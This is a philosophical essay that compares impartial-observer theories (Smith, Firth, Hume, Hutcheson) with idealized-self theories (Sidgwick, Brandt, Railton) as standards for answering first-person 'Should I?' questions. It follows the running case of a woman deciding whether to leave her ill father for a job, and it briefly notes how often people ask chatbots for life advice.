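# Impartial observer or idealized self: which should settle "What should I do?"

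## What "Should I?" asks, and who is imagined answering it

People ask friends, priests, doctors and, lately, chatbots questions like "Should I take this job?" and "Should I report my brother?" These are first-person should-questions, meaning that the person asking will have to act on the answer. Philosophers disagree about what makes an answer correct, and two well-developed proposals appeal to an imagined judge. Roderick Firth, and Adam Smith before him, imagined an impartial observer who knows the facts and has no personal stake in them. Peter Railton imagined an idealized self, who is the asker as she would be with full information and no errors of reasoning, but with her own character and attachments. Richard Brandt worked with both ideas at different points in his career.

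Suppose an employer in another city offers Ana a better job that would let her help a great many strangers. Her father is ill and cannot move with her. She asks, "Should I go?"

### What Ana may be asking

She may want to know whether the move would be good for her, which is a prudential question. A decent answer would consider the work, the prospects, the friends she would lose and the evenings she would spend worrying. Or she may want to know whether going is right, or whether she owes it to her father to stay, which is a moral question. Or she may have thought about all that already and want to know what to do, all things considered. The answer would then be an overall ought, if there is such a thing. Baker denies that there is in *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter*, and Brown (2024) defends the idea in *On scepticism about ought simpliciter*.

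The word "should" fits several kinds of claim equally well. Howard and Laskowski (2023), in *Robust vs Formal Normativity II*, illustrate this with the sentence "He should be here now." In a doctor's office, it may mean that being there is for the man's own good because he needs treatment. At a graduation, it may mean that a father ought to turn up for his child. A speaker looking at the clock may mean only that he has probably arrived.

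"Should" could have a single meaning and still be used to ask different questions, unlike "bank", which has several dictionary meanings. Baker thinks there are far too many oughts, but leaves room for the view that the word has one meaning which the context completes. "Is it far?" works this way, since the listener has to tell from context whether the speaker plans to walk or drive. A recruiter and a priest can both hear Ana's words correctly, but the recruiter will probably take her question to be about her career and the priest will probably take it to be about her father.

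Darwall (2017), in *What Are Moral Reasons?*, uses a smaller case to show how the readings differ. Rain is likely, which is a reason to take an umbrella, but umbrellas are a nuisance to carry, which is a reason not to. Suppose that comfort and convenience on balance favour taking one, but the only umbrella around belongs to somebody else, and taking it might be theft. The prudential verdict is the same as before, but there is now something to weigh against it. Darwall concludes that even a thorough prudential verdict can be incomplete, because it weighs all the considerations about the agent's own good and no others. An adviser could work out everything about Ana's future happiness and still count her father's loneliness only as something that might make her less happy.

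The moral question can also be about either what moral reasons favour or what is obligatory. Darwall separates the two and ties obligation to blame. On his account, an act is wrong if and only if it is the kind of act that would be blameworthy without an adequate excuse. Two people can then agree that the option that does the most good is morally best, but disagree about whether someone does wrong by declining it when it would require a heavy sacrifice from her. It might be morally best for Ana to go and help the strangers, yet not wrong for her to stay. If she meant "May I stay?" and her adviser tells her what would be morally best, she may wrongly conclude that she has a duty to go. Harman would resist this division, and denies that there is a distinctively moral ought.

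Separate verdicts are not enough, because Ana has to do something. She can believe without contradiction that she prudentially ought to go and morally ought to stay, but she cannot rationally intend both. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, concludes that "What should I do?", as people ask it when deciding what to do, needs an ought "full stop", and adds that advice naturally addresses the same question. This is plausible for deliberation but has exceptions for advice. Someone who visits a careers counsellor, for example, may want only the prudential answer and plan to do the rest of the weighing at home.

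### Why anyone imagines a judge

Suppose it is clear which question Ana means. What would make an answer to it right?

Ana's present wishes are a poor guide, because people can want things that won't benefit them and not want things that would. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. Sobel also describes someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it on tasting it. Ana may long for the post because she has a false picture of the work, or dread it because she has never lived anywhere else. Other people's opinions are a problem too, because some people have a stake in her choice, such as the relative who would have to take over the visits to her father and the colleague who wants her current job.

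One response is to drop attitudes altogether and hold that the right answer is a fact independent of what anybody wants or approves of. Many philosophers accept this, but others find it hard to believe that something could be good for Ana if she would never warm to it, however well she understood it. Appealing to an imagined judge lets them keep the link to attitudes while removing the ignorance and, in the observer's case, the bias. In the theories that Kawall (2006) defends in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, the observer's approval makes acts right, rather than just reliably identifying which acts are right. Sobel describes a parallel claim that a person's informed desires ground her good rather than merely track it.

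David Enoch has an objection, which Sobel sets out, that compares the judge to a watch. We clean a watch and check its battery because there is a correct time, and a watch in good order is more likely to show it. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, a dirty watch would do as well as a clean one. So anyone who insists on improving the judge seems to admit that there was already a right answer for the judge to find.

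Sobel replies by comparing full information to the precautions you might take to find out which ice cream flavour you like best. You might cleanse your palate between samples, vary the order, and make sure you haven't just brushed your teeth. These precautions help your preference respond to what the ice cream is actually like, without presupposing a correct favourite that exists apart from your liking. Full information likewise helps Ana's preference respond to what the post is actually like.

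This seems like a good answer for the idealized self. It helps the impartial observer less, because it explains why a judge should be well informed but not why a judge should have no stake. Sobel's argument concerns well-being, and nobody expects a person judging what is good for her to be impartial between her own tastes and other people's. A defender of the observer needs another reason for impartiality, presumably one based on the purpose of morality.

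### A standard is not a method

A standard of correctness is what makes an answer right, and a method is a way of finding that answer. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used this distinction to answer critics of act-utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. The critics had pointed to the difficulties and paradoxes that arise when people try to apply the theory to concrete situations. Bales replied that they had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. The confusion is easy to fall into because, as Hooker notes in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, it seems natural to suppose that anyone who accepts consequences as the criterion will also calculate them before choosing.

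People make the same complaint about imagined judges, that Ana can't consult an omniscient observer because nobody is omniscient. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, whom Kawall quotes, argues that we can neither take up such a position nor begin to anticipate the reactions of someone in it. Kawall answers that we can predict how a bat will react without having echolocation ourselves, and that reliable prediction is all we need. Kawall also cites Cynthia Stark's observation that Firth nowhere tells people to emulate the observer when they reason about particular cases. They can use whatever works, such as talking to people who will notice their biases, or looking at how someone they admire handled similar choices.

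Ana could spend a week in the other city, ask her father what he wants, and find somebody who made a similar move and regretted it. These steps are sensible whether the right judge is an impartial observer or her idealized self, so an adviser's method is weak evidence of the adviser's standard. A friend could ask Ana the same careful questions about her father to work out either what is fair to everyone or what she would want if she saw her situation clearly.

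Kiesewetter borrows a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. A fully informed judge would pick the cure. Jill should obviously give drug A, even though she knows the informed judge would not pick it. Kiesewetter concludes that what a person ought to do depends on the evidence available to her.

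Someone who wants to keep an all-knowing judge can ask the judge what a doctor who knows only what Jill knows should do, rather than which drug is best. An informed judge could answer "drug A" to that question. This solution seems available to both the impartial observer and the idealized self. But the question "What would a fully informed person say?" is incomplete until we decide how much of the asker's ignorance to hold fixed. For example, Ana doesn't know how quickly her father's illness will progress, and a judge who does know might give her an answer that would be reckless for her to act on.

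### Reasons that refer to the asker

"It would relieve a lot of people's pain" is an agent-neutral reason for Ana to go. One can state it in full without referring back to Ana. "He is my father" is an agent-relative reason for her to stay, because a full statement of it does refer back to the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* traces the distinction to Thomas Nagel and the labels to Derek Parfit, and illustrates it with a phone call that would cheer up a friend. If all that matters is that somebody ends up happier, the principle behind the reason is roughly this:

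*For any person p and act A: if A will make someone happy, p has a reason to do A.*

In that case a call to a stranger would do just as well, provided the stranger would be just as pleased. If it matters that she is a *friend*, the principle becomes:

*For any person p and act A: if A will make p's friend happy, p has a reason to do A.*

The only change is that "p" now appears in the condition after the "if". Both principles apply to everybody, so an agent-relative reason is not special pleading. If Ana may cite her father, anyone else may cite theirs. Such a reason is not necessarily selfish either, since a benefit to one's children is a standard example. The same situation can also provide both kinds of reason. The father's pain is a reason for anybody to help him, and Ana has a further reason because he is her father.

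Partiality means giving more weight to oneself, or to people one is close to, than to strangers. Darwall thinks moral common sense arguably permits some partiality, so that a person may sometimes decline an option without doing wrong if it is only slightly better for the world and very bad for her. Ana's case is awkward because favouring herself would probably lead her to go, while favouring her father would lead her to stay. The strangers' interests align with her own advancement, so the familiar picture of morality as a limit on self-interest doesn't fit her very well.

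The choice of judge doesn't settle in advance how much Ana's father counts, because an impartial observer need not count only agent-neutral reasons, nor an idealized self only agent-relative ones. An observer with no stake in Ana's family might still approve of people looking after their own parents, and a fully informed Ana might discover that she cares most about the strangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against a related confusion: a theory that bases reasons on informed desires explains what makes something a reason, but leaves open whether those reasons are agent-relative or agent-neutral.

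### Why the choice is now a practical one

For most of its history this was a dispute among philosophers, and a friend who advised Ana could ignore it. Companies now run systems that answer such questions in bulk. Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept roughly 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and looked for those in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives. It gave "Should I…?" as an example of how such questions start. About 6% qualified, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, and 26% of those were about work and careers. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an internal document, obtained by The New York Times, that puts the figure for ChatGPT at about 15% of conversations.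 The two percentages cover different products and probably different definitions of advice, so the gap means little.

The habit also seems to be growing. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied 68,000 prompts from public records of chatbot use and found that between 2023 and 2026 people increasingly treated the models as all-knowing authorities on personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. They also analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 participants, who were often unaware of how much they treated the models this way and were dissatisfied when they saw the results.

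A friend who misreads Ana's question gets one answer wrong, and probably knows her well enough to notice. A model that tends to treat "Should I go?" as "Would going be good for me?", or tends to weigh everyone's interests equally, will do so with a great many people who have an offer elsewhere and a parent at home. Its answers will lean one way or the other even if its developer has never thought about impartial observers or idealized selves.

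## The impartial observer: Smith and Firth

Suppose the colleague who wants Ana's current job tells her that turning the offer down would be wrong. Ana will discount his opinion even if she can't refute it, because he gains if she leaves. She would also discount the opinion of a stranger who didn't know about her father's illness, or of a cousin who gave it during a quarrel. People routinely discount moral opinions for such reasons, including their own. Roderick Firth, an American philosopher, based a theory on this habit in his 1952 paper "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer". He asked which flaws make us discount a moral judge's opinion, and imagined a judge who had none of them. If that judge would disapprove of Ana's going, she has none of the usual reasons to ignore him.

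This approach also explains why the judge should have no stake in the question, which the ice cream comparison could not do. People dismiss moral opinions because the speaker has a stake, but nobody dismisses Ana's report that she prefers pistachio just because she will be the one eating it. A standard for moral questions must account for this difference.

The theory also appeals to people who doubt that moral facts exist apart from anyone's responses, but who don't want to say that whatever a person or a society approves of is right. Ben-Moshe starts from this position in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*. If the responses that count are those of a judge under ideal conditions, everyone in Ana's town could believe that daughters must stay with their parents and still be mistaken. They might be badly informed, or swayed by concern for their own old age.

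### Firth's six traits

Firth held that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. This is a bold claim about what ethical words mean, since many people use the word "right" without having any observer in mind. But someone can reject this account of meaning and still accept the observer as the standard of correctness. Ben-Moshe notes that this is closer to how Richard Brandt used the idea in 1959.

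Firth's observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts. He knows how fast the father's illness will progress, whether the new post will survive its first year and what each of the strangers stands to gain, so he can't go wrong through ignorance. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, requires knowledge of only the relevant facts, which ought to be enough, so omniscience may look excessive. But deciding which facts bear on whether Ana may leave her father already looks like moral judgement, and the theorist doesn't have to do that in advance if the observer knows everything.

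One odd worry about an observer who knows everything is that some remote fact might sway him. In *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, Kawall imagines an observer whose view of a white lie depends on the weather on the fifth planet of Alpha Centauri. He replies that nobody has offered any reason to expect this. Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and knew a great deal about the lives of the poor, gave no weight to remote facts like these, and it is hard to see why learning more would have changed her.

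Firth left moral knowledge out because including it would make the theory circular. "Going is right" would then mean that somebody who knows whether going is right would approve of it. Gilbert Harman (1986), in *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator*, connects this with Socrates' question in Plato's *Euthyphro*, whether the gods love good actions because they are good or the actions are good because the gods love them. An observer theorist has to take the second option, so the observer must favour the act for some reason other than its being right, such as the relief it would bring.

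A person can know a fact without taking it in. Ana may know that the job would help thousands of people and feel nothing, then picture her father eating alone and feel a great deal. Firth therefore made the observer omnipercipient, meaning that the observer vividly imagines, all at once, what each option would be like for everyone it affects. This corrects for whichever side is harder to picture, which in Ana's case is probably the strangers.

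He is also disinterested, meaning that he has no interest directed at a particular person or thing merely because it is that one. He may want suffering to end, and even want sick parents in general to have their children nearby, but he cannot want this father or Ana in particular to come out ahead. A rough test is whether one can describe what he wants without using a name or a word like "my". This trait excludes both the colleague's bias and Ana's.

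People without a stake can still be spiteful. A former boss may gain nothing whichever way Ana chooses, yet hope the move goes badly because he never forgave her for resigning. Firth's observer is dispassionate, which restricts his emotions in the same way that disinterestedness restricts his interests, so he feels no jealousy or hatred towards particular individuals. He isn't cold, though the word suggests it, because the theory depends on his reactions, and a judge without feelings might not have any.

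Consistency is a weaker requirement. The observer reacts the same way to the same act whenever he considers it, whereas real judges can be harsher when they are tired. If his reactions varied, Ana's leaving could be right in the morning and wrong in the afternoon, although nothing about it had changed.

The observer is otherwise normal, and much of the theory rests on this requirement. A creature could be all-knowing, unbiased and perfectly consistent while caring about nothing, so ordinary human psychology has to supply the reactions that the other traits refine. Normality is also the vaguest trait on the list, because normal people differ a good deal in how they feel about parents, ambition and strangers.

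Firth deliberately left love and compassion out of his description of the observer. In a passage Campbell quotes, Firth grants that including them would not be a logical mistake, but denies that they necessarily make a man a better moral judge, however much they improve him as a person. He thinks their value to a judge comes from the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them. Love makes people pay attention and look beyond their own interests, but the observer already notices everything and has no private interests.

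This is persuasive about love, which is usually love of someone in particular and would bring the bias back, but less persuasive about compassion. A skilled bully knows what will hurt, can picture it vividly, and may have no grudge against his victim, but he doesn't object to the pain. Firth has to rely on the observer's normality to supply that objection.

Campbell prefers to build the concern in explicitly. His observer cares impartially about the welfare of conscious creatures and otherwise has the simplest psychology that knowledge and rationality allow. The result is a form of utilitarianism, and Campbell even accepts what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members are very happy. Kawall suggests a variant in which the omniscient observer is virtuous, but admits that it would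 need an independent account of the virtues. Additions like these make the observer's verdicts easier to predict, but they do so by settling beforehand some of the questions people wanted him to answer.

### One standard for every asker

Firth called his theory absolutist in a narrow sense. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, explains that Firth counts an analysis as relativistic if it makes essential use of egocentric terms, such as "I", "me", "this" and "now". What "I" refers to depends on who is speaking. Firth's formula contains no such word. When Ana, her father and the employer each ask whether it would be wrong for her to go, they are all asking how the same kind of observer would react, so a single answer is correct for all of them.

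The observer may reach different answers for two people who each have a job offer and a sick parent, because other facts can differ. For example, one woman's father may have three sons living on his street.

An advantage of Firth's analysis is that it makes moral disagreement real. If each person's moral claims described only that person's attitudes, Ana could say that leaving is fine, her brother could say that it is wrong, and both could be describing themselves correctly. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth on this ground. On his analysis, Ana and her brother make incompatible claims about how the same impartial observer would react.

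But Firth's absolutism does not guarantee that ideal observers will agree with each other. His formula refers to *any* ideal observer, and two judges could have all six traits and still differ in temperament. Suppose one would approve of Ana's going and the other would disapprove. Then it is not true that every ideal observer would approve, or that every one would disapprove, so her going would be neither right nor wrong. Ben-Moshe cites the philosopher Thomas Carson, who concluded that if ideal observers agree about only some moral issues, the theory falls between extreme objectivism and extreme relativism. They would presumably agree about torture. They seem likelier to disagree about Ana's choice, which is much more like the questions people take to an adviser.

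### The Scottish spectators

Firth wrote that a plausible description of his observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe objects that it is unclear why the reactions of such a remote judge should bind or move us. The Scottish philosophers who developed the idea of an impartial observer two centuries before Firth described a more recognisably human figure.

Francis Hutcheson and David Hume compared moral qualities to colours. As Harman explains the comparison, an object is red if it would look red to normal people in good light, even if it looks orange under a yellow lamp. Similarly, an act is wrong if it would displease impartial people who knew the facts, even if biased people on the scene applaud it. The spectator can judge from a full enough description without watching the act, so the test also applies to acts that someone is still deciding whether to perform.

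Harman admits that the comparison has serious problems. Some wrong act might have been right if impartial spectators had considered it, because it would then have served as such a useful example. One fix is to have the spectators judge the act as it actually was and ignore the effects of their own attention. Harman suspects that other versions of the problem would remain.

What these spectators approve of depends on what moves them, and Hutcheson's spectator is moved by benevolence. Hutcheson thinks people are born liking others' happiness and disliking their misery, and a spectator with no stake in the matter has only these feelings to judge by. Since he likes happiness whoever has it, he approves more of acts that produce more of it, and the best act is the one that produces the most. Hutcheson drew this conclusion himself, writing of "the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers". In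 Ana's case, her father's unhappiness counts no more than anyone else's would, so if the strangers gain enough, Hutcheson's spectator wants her to go.

Hume reached a similar view by a different argument. He thought picturing another person's pain is painful, and called this sympathy. He also thought an act makes us think of its usual effects, so a spectator judging Ana would react partly to what tends to happen when people leave sick parents, even if her father would cope rather well. Harman concludes that Hume's theory, so far as it is utilitarian, leans towards rule utilitarianism, which holds that an act is right to the extent that acts of its kind make people happier.

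Adam Smith thought Hume had misunderstood sympathy. We can know exactly how upset a man is about a scratch on his knee without sympathising with him, because we think he is overreacting. Smith's spectator imagines himself in the other person's situation and approves of that person's reaction if it matches the one he imagines having. He would not approve of the man howling over his scratch if he imagined that he would only wince.

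This difference keeps Smith's theory from being utilitarian. Hutcheson's spectator observes quantities of happiness and misery, which can be added. Smith's spectator compares one reaction with another, so he may not sympathize with even a very intense pain if it is out of proportion to its cause, and his comparisons don't produce a total. He does weigh one person's interests against another's, and Smith says he must view them "from the place and with the eyes of a third person". But according to Ben-Moshe, he considers each person's interests in the context of that person's own perspective, and does not merge everyone's desires into a single system to satisfy as fully as possible. To judge Ana's case, he would imagine having an ailing father and a tempting offer, and see whether he shared her reluctance to leave. The number of strangers she could help would be part of the situation he imagines,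 but the procedure gives him no way to settle the matter by arithmetic.

The spectator's response depends a great deal on what he brings of himself when he imagines this. A spectator who never got on with his own father might put himself in Ana's place and want to leave. Ben-Moshe finds two kinds of sympathy in Smith. In the first, the spectator imagines being himself in Ana's situation. In the second, which Ben-Moshe thinks fully develops only from the impartial standpoint, he imagines being Ana in Ana's situation. The second kind seems the better test for a question like hers, and it brings Smith's spectator much closer to the asker than Firth's observer.

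Making the spectator so human also creates a problem for Smith, since human spectators have learned how people around them behave. Harman points out that a spectator imagining himself in someone's place will imagine behaving as others expect, because he too wants their sympathy. In a town where daughters always stay, Ana's wish to leave may strike him as excessive for that reason alone. Smith accepted some of this. He remarked that manners considered highly polite in Russia would seem barbarous at the French court, and he thought that a nation's manners on the whole suit its situation.

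Ben-Moshe's remedy has two stages. A society first develops a spectator who applies its standards fairly and with knowledge of the facts. A universal spectator then emerges who considers everyone an action affects, including people whom local custom ignores, and his verdicts limit what custom can authorise. This is partly a reconstruction, because Smith's text can be read as describing one spectator or many. The remedy deals with Ben-Moshe's examples, slavery and genocide. It helps less with Ana, because the local spectator already considers her father, the strangers and Ana herself, and the open question is how much a daughter should give up.

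### Judge and judged in one person

Smith was at least as interested in how people judge themselves as in how they judge their neighbours. He wrote of examining his own conduct that "I divide myself, as it were, into two persons". One is the judge, and the other is the person who acted or is about to act.

Smith thinks people learn in childhood to judge themselves as an impartial observer would. A child wants the sympathy of parents and other onlookers, but finds that they don't feel its disappointments as strongly as it does. It starts to look at itself through their eyes to know how much to hold back, and with practice this becomes a habit. Later it discovers that real onlookers are often misinformed or have something to gain. By then it wants to deserve praise as well as receive it, so it imagines an onlooker without those faults. Smith calls this imagined onlooker conscience.

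Ana can do this without being omniscient, by asking how her leaving would look to someone who knew the facts and had no connection with her, her father or the employer. This will probably correct whatever self-love has exaggerated, as Smith intended. She might also realize that she would never blame another woman for going, and that she has been too hard on herself.

### Does someone making a decision need a spectator?

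Harman once objected, in a 1977 textbook, that this approach starts from the wrong place, because a person deciding what to do is not a member of an audience. If the spectator comes first, the moral agent seems to aim at a performance the spectator will like, which is too "outer directed" to be a moral motive. If Ana sat with her father while thinking how well it would look to an impartial person, we would think less of her.

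The distinction between a standard and a method deals with part of this. Ana can intend only to keep her father company, and the spectator's approval can make that right even if she never thinks about it. Harman sees this, but thinks it leaves unexplained why decent people are moved to do what impartial spectators would approve of, which can hardly be a coincidence.

Hutcheson's explanation is that the same benevolence moves both the agent and the observer. Harman rejects this because general benevolence is weak. Most people's reluctance to kill, steal or break a promise is far stronger than their goodwill towards mankind, and often as strong as their self-interest. Hume relies more on self-interest, since people who cheat soon find nobody will deal with them. That motive is strong enough, but it is the motive of Kant's shopkeeper, who gives children the right change because a reputation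 for cheating would be bad for business.

Smith appeals to the desire to be worthy of praise. Harman points out that this doesn't help as it stands, because on Smith's theory, to be worthy of approval is to be such that an impartial spectator would approve. The agent still seems to be playing to an audience, though now an imaginary one. Harman finds the answer in the story about childhood. The inner judge is the agent herself, looking at things in a certain way, and what she sees changes what she wants. Someone who regularly considers cheating from the victim's side as well as her own comes to dislike cheating. She began looking at things this way to win sympathy, but it has given her a moral outlook. She now cares about the same things as the spectator, so she no longer needs to think about approval.

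This is a good reply to the charge of vanity, and Harman withdrew the objection. But it explains how the spectator's view comes to move people who have had the right upbringing, and doesn't show that his view should decide the matter for someone who has not. It is also awkward that Smith himself calls the agent under examination "the person whom I properly call myself". Ana can take up the judge's position for an evening, but she is still the agent who has to go or stay, and whose father is involved.

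Harman ends by leaving open an alternative, an "ideal agent" or "ideal practical reasoner" theory, which would begin with a person's reasons for acting. In the version he sketches, these reasons typically come from principles that she accepts as a member of a group and intends to follow. If Ana's family members have always looked after one another, and she accepts that principle, she has a reason to stay that doesn't depend on any observer.

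If she accepted no such principle, it would be hard to show that she had that reason under the ideal-reasoner theory, but an impartial spectator could still disapprove of her leaving. People who think morality can bind those who don't accept it will count this in the spectator's favour, while those who think a reason must be able to connect with what the agent already accepts will count it against him. Harman said he was not sure how to choose between the two theories.

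### Brandt's version with an "I" in it

According to the encyclopedia entry *Brandt, R. B. (1910–1997)*, Richard Brandt spent three summers in the 1940s on a Hopi reservation and recorded what he learned in *Hopi Ethics* (1954). In that book he suggested an analysis that sounds much like Firth's. As Harman reports it, when I call an act wrong, I mean that I would feel bound not to do it if I were normal and unbiased and knew all the facts.

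The important difference is that each speaker now uses "I" to refer to an improved version of themselves, whose reaction counts. This makes the analysis relativistic in Firth's sense. It can still support moral principles that apply to everyone, because speakers may think that they would hold all people to the same rules if they were impartial and informed.

Harman sets out an objection from the philosopher Charles Stevenson. Suppose A says that abortion is wrong and B says that it isn't. On Brandt's analysis, A is claiming that she would feel obligated not to have an abortion if she were impartial and informed, and B is claiming that she herself would not. Both claims could be true. Yet the two women think they disagree, and if they are using words in the normal way, they surely do. Brandt abandoned the analysis in *Ethical Theory* (1959), where he used an observer under the name "Qualified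 Attitude Method". Ben-Moshe reads him as using it chiefly to say when a moral judgement is correct.

The objection is weaker when a person is only asking herself what to do, because only one "I" is involved. It applies again when she asks for advice. If a friend tells Ana that leaving would be wrong, then on the 1954 analysis he is telling her how he would feel if he were impartial and well informed. She can't simply adopt the sentence, because if she said it, it would describe how she would feel. To answer the question as she would ask it, he would have to work out how an impartial and well-informed Ana would feel, which he might be able to do if he knew her well.

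This version of Ana keeps her own temperament, unlike Firth's observer, but she has to set aside the special concern she feels for her father as his daughter. Ana could reasonably ask why becoming better informed should require her to give up that concern, since it is much of what makes the decision hard for her.

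## The idealized self: Brandt and Railton

If Ana imagines her idealized self as the judge, she can become better informed without giving up her special concern for her father, because that self is still his daughter. What is good for the actual Ana is what this better-informed self would want for her.

This is an answer to a prudential question. In *Facts and values*, first published in 1986, Railton (2003) discusses only non-moral goodness, which is what people disagree about when they argue over which lives are good to lead. He and Brandt each have a separate account of moral rightness. If Ana is asking whether she owes it to her father to stay, her idealized self's wishes don't obviously settle that. But many people who ask "Should I take this job?" are asking about their own lives, and it would be odd to answer them by consulting a judge who has no particular interest in how their lives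 turn out.

### Sidgwick's formula

The idea goes back at least to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics*. Sidgwick begins with Hobbes's view that a man calls good whatever he desires, and considers only what a man desires for its own sake and for himself. Even then, people want things that they know are bad for them, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them, because they foresee the bad effects but don't feel them in advance. People are also sometimes disappointed when they get exactly what they wanted. Nor is the strength of a desire a good measure of how good its object is. Prudent people learn to stop longing for perfect health or great wealth they can't have, but they don't conclude that perfect health has become less good.

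Sidgwick therefore turns to what a person would desire if he thought he could get it and had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of having it. The emotional part matters because Ana could correctly predict that she will spend her Sundays alone without having any sense of what that would be like.

Something good in itself can have bad effects, so Sidgwick also needs an account of a person's good on the whole. He defines a person's future good on the whole as what that person would now desire and seek if he accurately foresaw, and fully realised in imagination, all the consequences of every course open to him. Sidgwick rejects the alternative of testing a choice by whether the person later regrets it, because some conduct changes what people want. A man might live "the life of a contented pig" until death without regretting it, although he could have been something better.

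Suppose that after three years away Ana would stop minding how seldom she saw her father. Her lack of regret would prove little, because the move would have taken away the feeling that might have made her regret it. Sidgwick's formula concerns what she would choose today if she could fully imagine both that later indifference and the life she would have had at home. She might find the change appalling or a relief.

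The formula mentions only facts, some of them hypothetical, and makes no value judgement, so it attracts anyone who doubts that there are independent facts about what is good. Sidgwick himself had reservations. He found it somewhat paradoxical to say that people ordinarily mean anything so elaborate, and he thought that, according to common sense, the desire for one's own good has authority over conflicting impulses. He preferred to define a person's good as what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason and only her own existence counted. He defined good without qualification in the same way, except that she would care equally about all existence. Both definitions appeal to reason, which the factual formula does not. Brandt and Railton took up the factual version.

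### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt tested desires one at a time and drew on clinical psychology to work out how facts would change them. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that desires can't be true or false as beliefs can, but exposure to facts and logic can weaken, strengthen or create them. According to Brandt, we can criticise a desire only by showing what would happen to it if facts and logic influenced it as much as possible. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy.

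Suppose Ana dreads living in a big city because she got lost in one when she was six. Brandt's test applies to desires and aversions that people have for their own sake, so she first sets aside any thoughts about the consequences of living there and checks that the dread remains. If she had objected only to the rents, she could simply have looked them up. Next she gathers the relevant information, such as how easily an adult with a phone can find her way home. She then has to picture these facts as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time, perhaps when she is feeling the dread. She has to do this repeatedly, since one attempt is unlikely to undo an association she has had since childhood. Brandt counts the dread as irrational if this process would eventually remove it, and as rational if it would survive. Any new desire that the process would produce also counts as rational.

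Brandt allows only information to change a person's desires and aversions. He rules out the influence of somebody's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. Real therapists use many of these, but each could bring in values from outside. If a therapist told Ana that a grown woman ought to be able to cope with a city and her dread then faded, we wouldn't know whether the facts or the shame had changed her.

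Brandt then proposes to replace the word "good" with "rationally desired". He claims that we can use the new phrase to make every identifiable point we could make with the old word, and some we couldn't, though he does not claim that people already mean this by "good". Sennett suspects that Brandt would count a point as identifiable only if the new phrase could express it.

A more serious problem is that a desire can survive the facts because it is stubborn. Brandt admits that people learn some desires so firmly when young that nothing will extinguish them, and he accepts that these count as rational. Sennett mentions an alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends through drinking. If his craving withstands every reminder of this, it passes Brandt's test. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes Brandt as wanting to "keep some touch with reality", so that a desire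 is irrational only to the extent that the procedure would actually diminish it. According to the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, the test therefore separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational desires from irrational ones.

Sennett suggests a third category, neither rational nor irrational, for desires that the facts neither weaken nor strengthen. This seems right for Ana's love for her father, which probably doesn't rest on a mistake and which no list of facts could justify. But the alcoholic's craving would belong in the same category, and we need some way to tell them apart. One obvious difference is that the alcoholic, knowing all the facts, may well wish he didn't want to drink, while Ana doesn't wish she didn't love her father.

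### Railton's informed adviser

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, a version of him with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his environment, and flawless reasoning about means to ends. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want if he were in A's actual condition and circumstances. A fully informed alcoholic could still crave a drink, yet answer that he would want his actual self not to crave it.

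Railton asks what A+ would want for A rather than for himself, because becoming A+ changes what a person needs. A+ already has all the information, so he doesn't want more, but he may very much want A to seek some. Ana's idealized self would gain nothing from a week in the other city, but she would probably want Ana to go and look.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which travellers often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen the dehydration. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, knows this. He also knows that plenty of clear fluids would quickly help, even with the homesickness, and just how unpleasant Lonnie would find them. Given all this, he might well want to want clear liquids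 if he were in Lonnie's place, or at least to act as though he did.

Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about him and his situation, including his dehydration and what it will lead to, the drinks he can get, and the tastes he has or could acquire. Railton calls such facts the reduction basis. He holds that they give Lonnie an interest in clear liquids and explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. An ideally informed person might give a certain rate of decay a probability of one in five, but the laws of physics make that figure right, and the person's judgement only reflects those laws.

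Unlike an observer whose approval makes acts right, Railton's idealized self therefore only identifies an answer that was already right. This also helps with Enoch's watch example, because it explains why we would want Lonnie-Plus to be well informed. But the answer still depends on what Lonnie is like, and a traveller with a different constitution might need something else.

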